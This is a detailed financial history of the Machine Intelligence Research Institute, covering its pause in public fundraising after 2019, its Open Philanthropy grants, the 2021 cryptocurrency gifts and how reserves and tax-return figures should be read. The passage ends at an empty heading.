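# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped and resumed public fundraising, 2020–2026

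## What MIRI is and how it was funded up to the 2019 fundraiser

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Much of MIRI's funding has come from that movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. At first the founders meant to build an advanced AI themselves. The purpose they gave the tax authority, which stood until 2006, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research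 Institute*.

For most of the years since, MIRI has done technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Much of this research was mathematical, including work on how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself and how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. By late 2019 MIRI also employed engineers, who wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell, and it expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020.

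This kind of research earns no money, so MIRI depended on grants and donations, most of which came from a few sources. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports 2018 income of just over $5.1 million from 637 contributors. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $1.4 million. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.02 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of effective altruist donations, gave $529,000. These three sources supplied about 58% of the total. The public campaign at the end of the year raised $951,000, or about 19%.

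The same pattern holds over MIRI's whole history. MIRI's *Top Contributors* reports 4,813 donors in total, while its *Transparency and Financials* lists a dozen that have given $500,000 or more.

Open Philanthropy's grants also made planning easier because they ran for several years. It awarded $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). In February 2019 it awarded another $2,652,500 over two years, a figure that includes money added that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). Spread evenly over their terms, the two grants came to about $2.6 million for 2019. The next grant, in 2020, was $7.7 million, more than the first two combined.

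### Reserves, runway and the tax returns

A fundraiser is a public campaign with a stated goal and a closing date. MIRI's year-round donate page is not a fundraiser, and neither is a grant that staff arrange directly with a foundation.

Reserves are the money a nonprofit holds and can spend on future work. Runway is the number of years those reserves would last, calculated by dividing them by expected yearly spending. An organisation with $3 million in reserves and a yearly budget of $2 million has a runway of a year and a half. A bigger budget can shorten runway even when reserves do not shrink.

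Outsiders seldom see a charity's reserves directly, but they can see its Form 990, a public return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file every year. Each return includes the organisation's net assets, which are what it owns minus what it owes. The news organisation ProPublica collects the figures, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has MIRI's from 2010 onwards.

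At the end of 2019, MIRI owned $9.07 million and owed $0.45 million, so its net assets were $8.62 million. It expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020, so those net assets gave it a runway of 1.27 years, or about fifteen months. MIRI's own estimate at the time was 1.2 to 1.4 years, so net assets were a fair guide to its reserves.

Net assets are an imperfect measure of MIRI's reserves. They can include assets that can't be spent on salaries, such as the office renovation MIRI paid for in 2018, which its audited accounts treat as a fixed asset. MIRI's own estimate of its reserves included grants that it thought very likely but had not yet received. The yearly surplus or deficit on the return can also be misleading. In 2019 MIRI spent $1.29 million more than it took in, but its net assets fell by only $285,000. A Form 990 records some changes, such as corrections to earlier years and changes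 in the price of unsold investments, directly in net assets rather than as revenue or expenses.

### The December 2019 appeal

MIRI's last fundraiser before the pause ran from 2 to 31 December 2019, with a goal of $1 million. MIRI (2019) based its appeal on growth. At the end of 2017, it had set out to hire around ten research staff in two years. It had hired eight, with a ninth due in February, and wanted about ten more by the end of 2021. It also planned to run ten recruiting workshops for computer scientists in 2020, up from eight.

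Growth had already cost more than MIRI had told donors to expect. A year earlier it had published an estimate of $4.4 million to $5.5 million for 2019, and the actual figure came to around $6 million. For 2020 it projected $6.4 million to $7.4 million, with $6.8 million as its best single guess. Raising $1 million would bring reserves to between 1.25 and 1.5 years of spending, which MIRI described as "exactly where we want to be". With that much in hand it could keep hiring and could stand behind the salaries it promised. (Its later target was higher, at two years.)

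The $1 million goal would cover less than eight weeks of MIRI's spending at $6.8 million a year. Larger funders covered most of the budget. When a reader on the EA Forum asked whether any large grants were on the way, MIRI (2019) replied that it had set the goal after counting every grant it knew of or thought very likely.

The campaign raised $601,120, a total that includes matching funds, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* counts 259 donors, but it counts all anonymous donors as one, and there were more of them than in earlier years. A fifth of the total arrived in one minute on 3 December, when Facebook offered to match donations to charities and its $7 million in matching funds ran out within 14 seconds. Only two donors gave more than $50,000, and none gave more than $100,000.

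MIRI had missed its goal by just under $400,000, or about three weeks of spending. It said it could still carry out most of its growth plans, and put its reserves at 1.2 to 1.4 years, slightly under the range it had wanted.

The two previous campaigns had raised more, with about $950,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's expenses nearly tripled, from $2.1 million in 2017 to $6.05 million in 2019. The 2017 fundraiser had brought in more than MIRI spent that year, but the 2019 fundraiser covered about five weeks of spending. Another $2.5 million campaign would have paid for well under half of the 2020 budget.

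### Why the appeal fell short

MIRI offered eight possible reasons for the result and said it did not know how much each had mattered. Its figures from the year before allow a rough check on some of these reasons.

The best-supported explanation is the loss of matching offers. MIRI's donors could use three outside matching campaigns in 2018, but only Facebook's in 2019. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 total, or roughly $350,000. The drop from 2018 to 2019 was also about $350,000. Most of the missing money had come from the Double Up Drive, a campaign run by professional poker players, which matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI in 2018.

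Some donations were still matched in 2019. Facebook added $45,915, and some employers matched their staff's donations, as they had in 2018, when those matches came to $62,000. Excluding matches, donors' own giving fell from about $600,000 to at most $555,000, and perhaps to around $490,000 if employers gave as much as before. This decline is much smaller than the headline totals suggest, and reduced matching may have contributed to it, since MIRI thought some supporters gave partly because of the match.

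Low cryptocurrency prices explain less of the drop from 2018 to 2019. MIRI pointed out that ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, was worth far less than during the 2017 campaign, and some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price. But prices were already low in December 2018, and cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the money raised in that year's fundraiser, or about $57,000. If none of them had given in 2019, the loss would have accounted for a sixth of the decline. The price of ETH explains the fall from 2017 to 2018 much better.

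The tax-law explanation also has a timing problem. Changes to the US rules on individual deductions took effect in 2018 and left many households with no tax benefit from an ordinary year's giving. Some donors therefore saved up several years' gifts and made them all at once. Because the new rules already applied during the 2018 campaign, they could explain a further drop in 2019 only if a number of people had made their combined gift in 2018 and then skipped a year. MIRI was still thinking about its next fundraiser at that point, and wondered whether to start it in 2020 and end it in 2021 so that donors could choose the tax year that suited them.

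Chance alone may explain the 2019 shortfall. Each year's total depended heavily on one to four large donors, a fair number of whom gave only once or occasionally. A single additional gift of $400,000 would have met the 2019 goal. This is a reason to be careful with all the other explanations on the list, because a result that depends on so few people is weak evidence of what the remaining donors thought.

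When supporters had asked whether to give now or later, MIRI had leaned towards now, which probably brought some later donations forward into 2017 and 2018. MIRI also suspected that its larger budget had led some people to think an extra dollar would do less good there than elsewhere. Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs to donate had since left them to work on the problems directly, a change that MIRI linked to advice from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These explanations are plausible, but MIRI gave no numbers for any of them.

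### Private research as a fundraising problem

One reason on MIRI's list was its own decision, announced in November 2018, to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) defines this as keeping results inside the institute unless staff explicitly decide to release them, usually because they expect some specific benefit to safety.

MIRI gave several reasons for this. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from coming up with better ones. It also doubted that other researchers would get much from those ideas. Finally, it worried that a real advance in understanding alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and it thought nobody could reliably predict which insights would do so. Researchers with this worry in mind tended to avoid whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats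 where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

The same document listed harder fundraising among the policy's drawbacks. MIRI wrote that prospective donors would see less of its work and so find it harder to know whether it deserved their support. It expected to feel the full effect of this, but thought the policy workable partly because a lack of money limited it less than in earlier years.

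The forecast held up. In its review of the 2019 campaign, MIRI reported that several donors had raised the policy as an obstacle. Some disagreed with it. Others felt that without more published research they could not compare MIRI with other places to give, which is understandable, since outsiders cannot easily tell a group that withholds important results out of caution from one that has none.

The appeal did little to help such donors. It quoted Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who said that progress in 2019 had been "slower than expected" and that he had hoped for more exciting results by then. He also said he felt steadily less confused and believed the work was on a productive track. MIRI arguably deserves credit for including such a candid, disappointing report in a request for money, but readers could not check whether progress had been slow or whether the work was on a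 productive track. Donors could still judge the work that MIRI did publish, which in 2019 included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue goals of its own.

It is hard to say how much money the policy cost MIRI. MIRI announced it only days before the 2018 fundraiser, which still beat its main target of $500,000. The 2019 campaign was the first to follow a full year of private research, so if the policy drove supporters away, the effect should have appeared then. Donors' own giving did fall that year, by between $45,000 and $110,000 on the estimates above. Secrecy can account for only part of that drop, alongside the other explanations, but it may also have kept away new donors who would have helped MIRI reach $1 million.

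Open Philanthropy, MIRI's most important funder, continued its support despite the policy. It added to its two-year grant in November 2019, when the research had been private for a year, and its support for 2019 was more than four times what the December appeal raised.

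## December 2020: the first winter without a fundraiser

In December 2020, MIRI announced that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter. The two large cryptocurrency gifts often cited as the reason for the pause arrived in May 2021, five months later.

MIRI (2024) attributed the long gap between fundraisers to "the major support we received in 2020 and 2021" and to its scaled-back research plans. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) also treats the two years together, which makes the order of events easy to miss. The 2021 gifts came after the pause had begun, so they help explain only why it lasted so long. Most of the major support in 2020 came from Open Philanthropy.

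### The 2020 Open Philanthropy grant

In April 2020, MIRI announced a two-year Open Philanthropy grant of $7,703,750, its largest grant up to then. Open Philanthropy was also due to pay about $1.06 million that year, the second half of its 2019 grant. Together they provided an average of $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, which MIRI put at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. MIRI's actual spending averaged $7.26 million a year, so the prediction was accurate.

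That month, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, gave MIRI $300,000, half of what MIRI had assumed when it estimated its reserves in 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. Even so, MIRI said it was in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow its research team, and that spring it still planned to use the money for expansion.

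Open Philanthropy had expected Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, to pay for $1.46 million of the grant. Its own Holden Karnofsky had announced that Delo would provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to give away (*Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, 2019). In October 2020, US prosecutors charged Delo and three colleagues with wilfully failing to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged*). Delo pleaded guilty in 2022, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in March 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes*, 2025).

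After the charges, Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. It had never received any money from Delo, whose fortune came from cryptocurrency, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the affected grants in full. MIRI got the same amount as before.

A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and some trusted outside advisers set the amount by vote. Members read material from several organisations and discussed how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among them, with the option of saving part of it for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. For example, if one member of a two-person committee wanted to give an organisation nothing and the other wanted to give it $8 million, it would get $4 million.

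Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the funder had struggled to decide how large these grants should be and to understand each organisation well enough to oversee it. It also warns that individual donors sometimes overestimate how deeply Open Philanthropy has investigated the groups it funds. Donors who took MIRI's largest grant as proof that experts had checked its research would have made this mistake.

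### Open Philanthropy's doubts about the research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but published "strong reservations" about its research. MIRI had chosen five of its best recent results for review, all from Agent Foundations, its older and mostly mathematical research agenda. Open Philanthropy consulted four technical advisers and commissioned reviews from eight academics. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

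The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that solving these problems would be crucial to making advanced AI safe. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's leading systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

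MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need longer discussions than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, but donors could not judge the research even from a review this thorough.

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it, mainly because of its doubts about the research. It gave a smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its assessment. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others had, and with drawing technical people into the field.

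A year later Open Philanthropy made its much larger three-year grant, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's work on unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. On balance, the advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

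The 2020 grant was worth about $3.85 million a year, nearly eight times the 2016 grant. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and it let the committee set the amount. Its short explanation did not assess the mostly private research that MIRI had begun in 2017. The grant is therefore better evidence of Open Philanthropy's willingness to back a long shot than of its confidence in that research. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could keep the money if its research plans changed.

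### The failure of the 2017 research programme

By the end of the year, those plans had changed. The 2017 programme was an attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train most modern AI systems. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network, each meant to reduce its errors. The resulting system may work very well, but even the people who trained it may not understand how.

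MIRI wanted a method as widely useful as gradient descent, but one that produced systems people could understand and direct from the start. It did not expect the method to be as fast or efficient as existing ones. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, and wrote software to test their ideas on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tried on a computer before.

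This programme had given MIRI a good argument for raising money. MIRI's older research needed an unusual kind of mathematician who was hard to find. MIRI believed that the new work could use excellent engineers from many backgrounds, and that more money would therefore mean more engineers and faster progress. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) describes the directions MIRI pursued from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy".

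In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some of them hoped it might eventually lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem. After a slow 2019, he still expected exciting results before too long.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the focus of their work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was its slow progress. Soares thought the alignment field had to do its work before AI became as capable as people, so a project that moved too slowly was worth giving up even if it might eventually have succeeded.

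MIRI (2020) reported that many of its people, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff set out to rescue the projects. Others moved to different experiments, and a third group left MIRI, which was moving away from the kind of research that suited them best.

MIRI's other research continued. That year Scott Garrabrant published work on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. But the 2017 programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and donors never saw most of its results. In a comment on the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee called what was apparently the same programme "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced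 essentially nothing.

MIRI had nothing ready to replace the failed programme. It might take in researchers with a variety of approaches, or explore for a while and then commit to a completely new one. It might also carry some of the failed programme's ideas into later work. It did not expect to adopt the methods popular elsewhere, because its leaders remained pessimistic about most of those too.

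MIRI was also considering leaving Berkeley for good. During the pandemic, many of its researchers had moved into shared houses in fairly rural areas, where they worked together. They found the arrangement surprisingly productive.

### Why MIRI did not ask for money

In its December update, MIRI cited the state of its research and the year's income as reasons for not holding a fundraiser. It listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $1.1 million from other contributors. Together these came to about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. SFF is a grantmaking process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

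MIRI still welcomed donations through its website, but said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were "more solid". It gave no date. According to its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI was looking for "new angles of attack" on alignment.

MIRI also had no growth to pay for, whereas its fundraising appeal a year earlier had focused mainly on hiring. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its forecast, mainly because of the cost of moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. For 2021 it forecast spending between $6 million and $7.5 million, so even the top of the range was close to its 2020 spending.

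### Whether MIRI could afford to wait

MIRI's tax return for 2020 supports its claim that it did not need a fundraiser that winter. According to ProPublica, MIRI took in $7.84 million and spent $7.72 million, leaving a surplus of about $124,000. Contributions came to $7.63 million, about $1.2 million more than the total on the December list. Gifts that arrived after MIRI wrote its update may explain some of the gap. Open Philanthropy may also have paid more in 2020 than the $4.38 million on the list, which matches its average for two years.

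MIRI ended 2020 with $9.56 million in net assets, about $940,000 more than a year earlier. This was enough for about 1.4 years, based on either the $6.81 million it spent in 2021 or the midpoint of its own spending forecast. That was within the range MIRI had aimed for in 2019, and it got there without a fundraising campaign.

MIRI's finances were probably better than this. The Open Philanthropy grant was larger than all the contributions MIRI reported for 2020, so the return cannot have counted the whole grant as income for that year. If half of it was still to come, MIRI could expect another $3.85 million, which would bring its runway to about two years. MIRI had counted expected grants in its reserves before, so it may well have seen its finances this way.

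Another fundraiser like the one in 2019 would have added little to these figures. Still, $9.56 million was not a large sum for an organisation of MIRI's size. In 2016, Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no more time on fundraising if MIRI could run on $3 million to $4 million a year and had two years of reserves. By 2020 its budget was about twice that amount, and it had two years of reserves only if it counted grant money it had not yet received.

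MIRI had also held a fundraiser in 2018, when its finances were similar. Without the proceeds, its net assets at the end of that year would have been about $7.95 million, or 1.6 years of the spending it then expected for 2019, which is a slightly longer runway than it had in 2020. Counting unpaid grants in both years would make the runways roughly equal, at a little under two years each.

The main difference from the winter of 2018 was that MIRI no longer had a research programme it believed in and wanted to expand. It had enough money to wait, but the lack of a plan was at least as important to the decision. Some donors had already objected to funding research they could not see, and in a December 2020 campaign MIRI would have had to ask them for money before it had decided what to research.

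## May 2021: two cryptocurrency gifts worth $20 million

Five months after MIRI decided to skip its winter fundraiser, two cryptocurrency holders gave it a total of $19,970,988. This was 33 times what the 2019 fundraiser had raised. MIRI's net assets roughly tripled, from $9.56 million at the end of 2020 to $29.61 million a year later.

The larger gift was 3,001 MKR from an anonymous investor. MKR is the token of MakerDAO, a lending project on the Ethereum network, and its holders can vote on how the project runs. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The donor limited how much of the money MIRI could spend each year until 2025.

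The other gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who sent MIRI 1,050 ETH on 12 May 2021. MIRI valued the gift at $4,378,159, called it a surprise, and mentioned no limit on when MIRI could spend the money.

### The two donors

MIRI has not named the MKR donor, and its own pages disagree about which earlier gift came from the same person. When it announced the MKR gift, it credited the donor with $1.01 million in ETH in 2017. On its list of largest contributors, however, MIRI pairs the 2021 gift with one from 2018 and attributes the 2017 gift to someone else. (The list also has a third anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026.)

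MIRI did receive both of the earlier gifts. MIRI (2018) reported a $1.01 million Ethereum donation from May 2017. In its summer 2018 update, MIRI (2018) announced $1.02 million from a second investor, based in Canada. The amounts are so close that MIRI could easily have confused the two donors.

The disagreement hardly affects the finances. Either way, the donor had already given about $1 million, and the MKR brought their total to about $16.6 million, more than the $15.9 million Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI by April 2026.

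Buterin was also an established supporter who had given MIRI more than $1 million before May 2021, including $763,970 in ETH near the end of the 2017 fundraiser. In April 2026, MIRI put his total at $5,411,216, so he can have given at most about $33,000 in the five years after his May 2021 donation.

MIRI received less than 7% of the ETH that Buterin gave to charities that week. The makers of several dog-themed joke currencies had sent him large quantities of their tokens, presumably expecting him to keep them. He sold some of these for 15,719 ETH, worth about $63 million, according to Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation*. He then gave more than 16,000 ETH to charities, including 13,292 ETH to the charity evaluator GiveWell and 1,000 ETH to the Methuselah Foundation, which works on extending human life. Since he donated about as much ETH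 as he had just received, buyers of the joke currencies in effect paid for most of these gifts.

His largest donation, to a Covid-19 relief fund in India, included more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and was worth an estimated $1.2 billion (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). The coin's price was down about 30% the next day, according to KTVZ's *Ethereum co-founder donates $1 billion of shiba inu coin*.

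MIRI was fortunate to receive ETH, which was much easier to sell, though its price could still move quickly. KTVZ valued another 500 ETH that Buterin sent to the Indian fund at about $1.9 million, or $3,800 each, 9% below the price MIRI used for its own gift.

### How the time restriction worked

The MKR donation was time-restricted. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

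The table shows how much of the gift was still locked at the end of each year, assuming MIRI spent its full allowance. The last column shows the time-restricted balance in MIRI's accounts.

| End of year | Allowance for the year | Still locked under the donor's terms | Time-restricted balance in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $13,092,829 | $13,585,297 (estimate) |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $10,592,829 | $11,085,297 |
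| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $8,092,829 | $8,585,297 |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $5,592,829 | $6,085,297 |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $0 | $0 |

The 2022 and 2023 balances come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), the 2024 balance from its *Financial Statements* (2025), and the 2025 balance from its *Financial Statements* (2026). The 2021 estimate is the 2022 balance plus the $2.5 million allowance for 2022.

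The recorded balance fell by exactly $2.5 million in both 2023 and 2024, so MIRI treated the full allowance as spent each year. Money from different donors is interchangeable once it is in the bank, so MIRI could count the first $2.5 million of any year's costs against the gift. It spent more than that in every year of the period, with a low of $5.36 million in 2022.

From 2022 to 2024, the recorded balance was always $492,468 higher than the donor's schedule implies, probably because the price of MKR fell between the day MIRI received the tokens and the day it sold them. MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its market value on arrival. If the tokens were worth $16,085,297 at that point, or about $5,360 each, MIRI lost $492,468 by selling them for $15,592,829. ProPublica lists almost the same loss, $495,133, on MIRI's asset sales in 2021.

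If so, MIRI's books overstated its restricted funds by about half a million dollars and understated its unrestricted funds by the same amount. Its total net assets were still correct.

In its May 2021 newsletter, MIRI wrote that the restriction made the gift work "like a multi-year grant". The comparison is fair for budgeting, because the allowance covered 37% of MIRI's spending in 2021 and MIRI could plan on the same amount every year until 2024.

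But the gift had two advantages over a grant paid in instalments. First, MIRI already had all the money, so it did not have to worry about a funder's circumstances changing, as Open Philanthropy's had in 2020 when it lost an expected co-funder.

MIRI could also invest the locked money while it waited. Its accounts for 2023 and 2024 classify all investment income as unrestricted, so it could spend any returns immediately. Any investment losses came out of its unrestricted money.

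### Why the whole gift counted as income in 2021

MIRI took in $25.56 million in 2021 and spent $6.81 million, according to ProPublica. This gave it a surplus of $18.75 million, most of which it could not yet spend.

Under US accounting rules, a charity generally counts a gift as income on receipt, even if the donor restricts when the charity can use it. The MKR belonged to MIRI from the day it arrived, and the donor's terms affected only when MIRI could spend the proceeds.

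MIRI's accounts divide net assets into those with donor restrictions and those without. MIRI recorded the locked part of the MKR gift as restricted, then moved $2.5 million into the unrestricted category each year. This transfer did not add to the year's total revenue, because MIRI had already counted the money in 2021.

As a result, the accounts make MIRI's budget look better than it was in 2021 and worse than it was in the following years. If MIRI had counted each part of the gift as income in the year it could spend it, its 2021 surplus would have been about $5.2 million, and its 2022 deficit on its tax return would have been $0.92 million rather than $3.42 million. The deficits in the later years therefore overstate MIRI's need for money, because they leave out the $2.5 million that became available each year.

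MIRI reported in its accounts that, at the end of 2024, it had $8.72 million in financial assets available for general spending within one year. This figure excluded all donor-restricted money, including the last part of the MKR gift, even though that part became available in 2025. Adding it back gives about $14.8 million. A donor who relied on the published figure would have underestimated what MIRI could spend in 2025 by about 40%.

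### When MIRI sold the tokens

MIRI announced the MKR gift the day after Buterin's donation and had already sold the MKR by then. It did not say when it sold Buterin's ETH, but it must have disposed of it by the end of 2021. Its accounts show only $6,712 of cryptocurrency sales in 2022, and at the end of that year it held only Stellar Lumens and a tiny amount of Ripple, together recorded at $126,637.

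MIRI probably got close to $4,170 per ETH. If the MKR sale caused a loss of $492,468, it accounts for all but $2,665 of MIRI's net loss on asset sales in 2021. Selling the ETH at $3,800, for example, would have added about $388,000 to the net loss, unless gains on other assets offset it. The simplest explanation is that MIRI sold the ETH soon after receiving it, though it may have sold later in the year at a similar price.

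### What selling early was worth

If MIRI had waited until April 2022 to sell its 1,050 ETH, it would have received about $3.5 million, which is about $880,000, or a fifth, less than the ETH was worth eleven months earlier. This estimate uses a price of about $3,333 per ETH, based on Fortune's (2022) report that Buterin gave 750 ETH, worth about $2.5 million, to a Ukrainian government aid initiative that month.

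The decision about the MKR mattered more because MKR made up 78% of the money. If the price had halved before MIRI sold, MIRI would have lost $7.8 million, more than it spent in all of 2021. A fall of 36%, to about $3,332 per token, would have reduced the gift to $10 million, which would still have covered the four yearly allowances but left nothing for 2025.

MIRI kept about 980,000 Stellar Lumens, cryptocurrency tokens that it had recorded at $126,085. Their value had risen to about $327,000 by the start of 2025. According to MIRI, it fell to $196,383 by the end of that year.

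In 2021, a large loss would have mattered more to MIRI than a gain of the same size. It had no large research project to expand, so it had no immediate use for another $20 million. Losing most of the gifts would have left it with about as much money as before, and it might soon have had to ask the public for more. MIRI also paid its staff in dollars, so selling the cryptocurrency let it plan much more reliably.

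Accounting rules at the time gave MIRI another reason to sell. Until 2025, it recorded cryptocurrency at its value when received and wrote that value down after a lasting fall in price, but did not raise it when the price rose. If MIRI had kept the tokens, its accounts could have shown large losses but no gains until it sold.

MIRI still faced some risk after selling the tokens, because it invested some of its money in shares. It began 2022 with $17.2 million in cash and about $12 million in investments, and the investments lost $2.43 million that year, about a fifth of their value. But they made up less than half of its money, while MKR and ETH would have made up about two-thirds of its net assets if it had kept all of both tokens.

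### How long the money could last

Without the two gifts, MIRI would have taken in about $5.6 million in 2021, $1.2 million less than it spent. It would have ended the year with about $9.6 million in net assets, enough for 1.4 years of spending at the 2021 rate. It had the same runway a year earlier, when it was already willing to go without a fundraiser.

With the gifts, MIRI had a runway of about 4.4 years. Without the $13.1 million that was still locked, it had about $16.5 million, enough for 2.4 years. That exceeded the two years of reserves Soares had wanted in 2016, even without counting future grants. MIRI later explained that the support it received in 2020 and 2021 had removed the need to raise more, and its finances at the end of 2021 support that explanation well.

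The time restriction barely changed this. If MIRI had kept spending $6.81 million a year and received no other income, it would have had $12.2 million in unlocked money at the end of 2022, $7.9 million at the end of 2023 and $3.6 million at the end of 2024. The last $5.59 million would then have become available in time to pay for 2025, and MIRI's money would have run out in the spring of 2026. The donor's limits would have forced a cut only if MIRI had wanted to grow quickly.

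## 2021 to 2024: living on reserves

MIRI spent $18.7 million from 2022 to 2024. Donations covered $3.4 million of that, about 18%, and investment income and small sources such as office-sharing fees covered another 10%. The remaining $13.4 million came from reserves MIRI had built up by the end of 2021.

The table's figures are in millions of dollars and come from MIRI's Forms 990, as collected by ProPublica. The last column is net assets divided by the following year's spending. For 2024, that spending is the $7.66 million reported for 2025 in MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

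| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Net assets ÷ next year's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.0 |

The last column relies on hindsight. It shows 5.6 years for 2021, although MIRI's spending at the time implied 4.4, because MIRI cut its spending by more than a fifth in 2022. By the end of 2024, MIRI had about half as much money as at the end of 2021 and was about to spend considerably more each year.

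### Why the deficits do not match the fall in net assets

The gap comes from unrealised gains and losses, which are changes in the price of unsold investments and are not counted as revenue on a Form 990. The unrealised figures below, in millions of dollars, come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025).

| Year | Deficit on the tax return | Unrealised gain or loss | Fall in net assets |
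|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.42 | −2.43 | 5.85 |
| 2023 | 5.02 | +0.91 | 4.10 |
| 2024 | 4.97 | +0.56 | 4.42 |

In 2022, MIRI spent less than in any other year from 2019 to 2024 and ran the smallest deficit of the three years. Its net assets still fell the most that year because its investments lost value.

### The fall in donations

Most of the drop in contributions from 2021 to 2022 reflects the two cryptocurrency gifts, which counted as 2021 income. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives the exact amount to subtract for them, $20,463,456. MIRI left this amount out as unusual grants when calculating whether enough of its support came from the public, a test that US charities of its type have to meet. Subtracting Buterin's gift leaves $16,085,297 for the MKR, which confirms the estimate of the tokens' value when MIRI received them.

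Excluding these gifts, MIRI's contributions fell by $3.71 million in 2022, from $5.31 million in 2021. The end of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant, worth about $3.85 million a year, could explain the whole fall. MIRI received only $936,000 in grants from all sources in 2022.

Contributions halved again from 2023 to 2024, but this time the drop was in money that donors restricted to particular purposes. They restricted $921,000 of the $1.2 million they gave in 2023 and $310,000 of the $596,000 they gave in 2024. Apart from the MKR gift, the only restricted money MIRI still held at the end of 2024 was for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI.

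The amount MIRI could use freely barely changed, at no more than $280,000 in 2023 and $286,000 in 2024. This was about 4% of its spending, so donors paid for much less of MIRI's own work than the 18% figure suggests.

### What the money paid for

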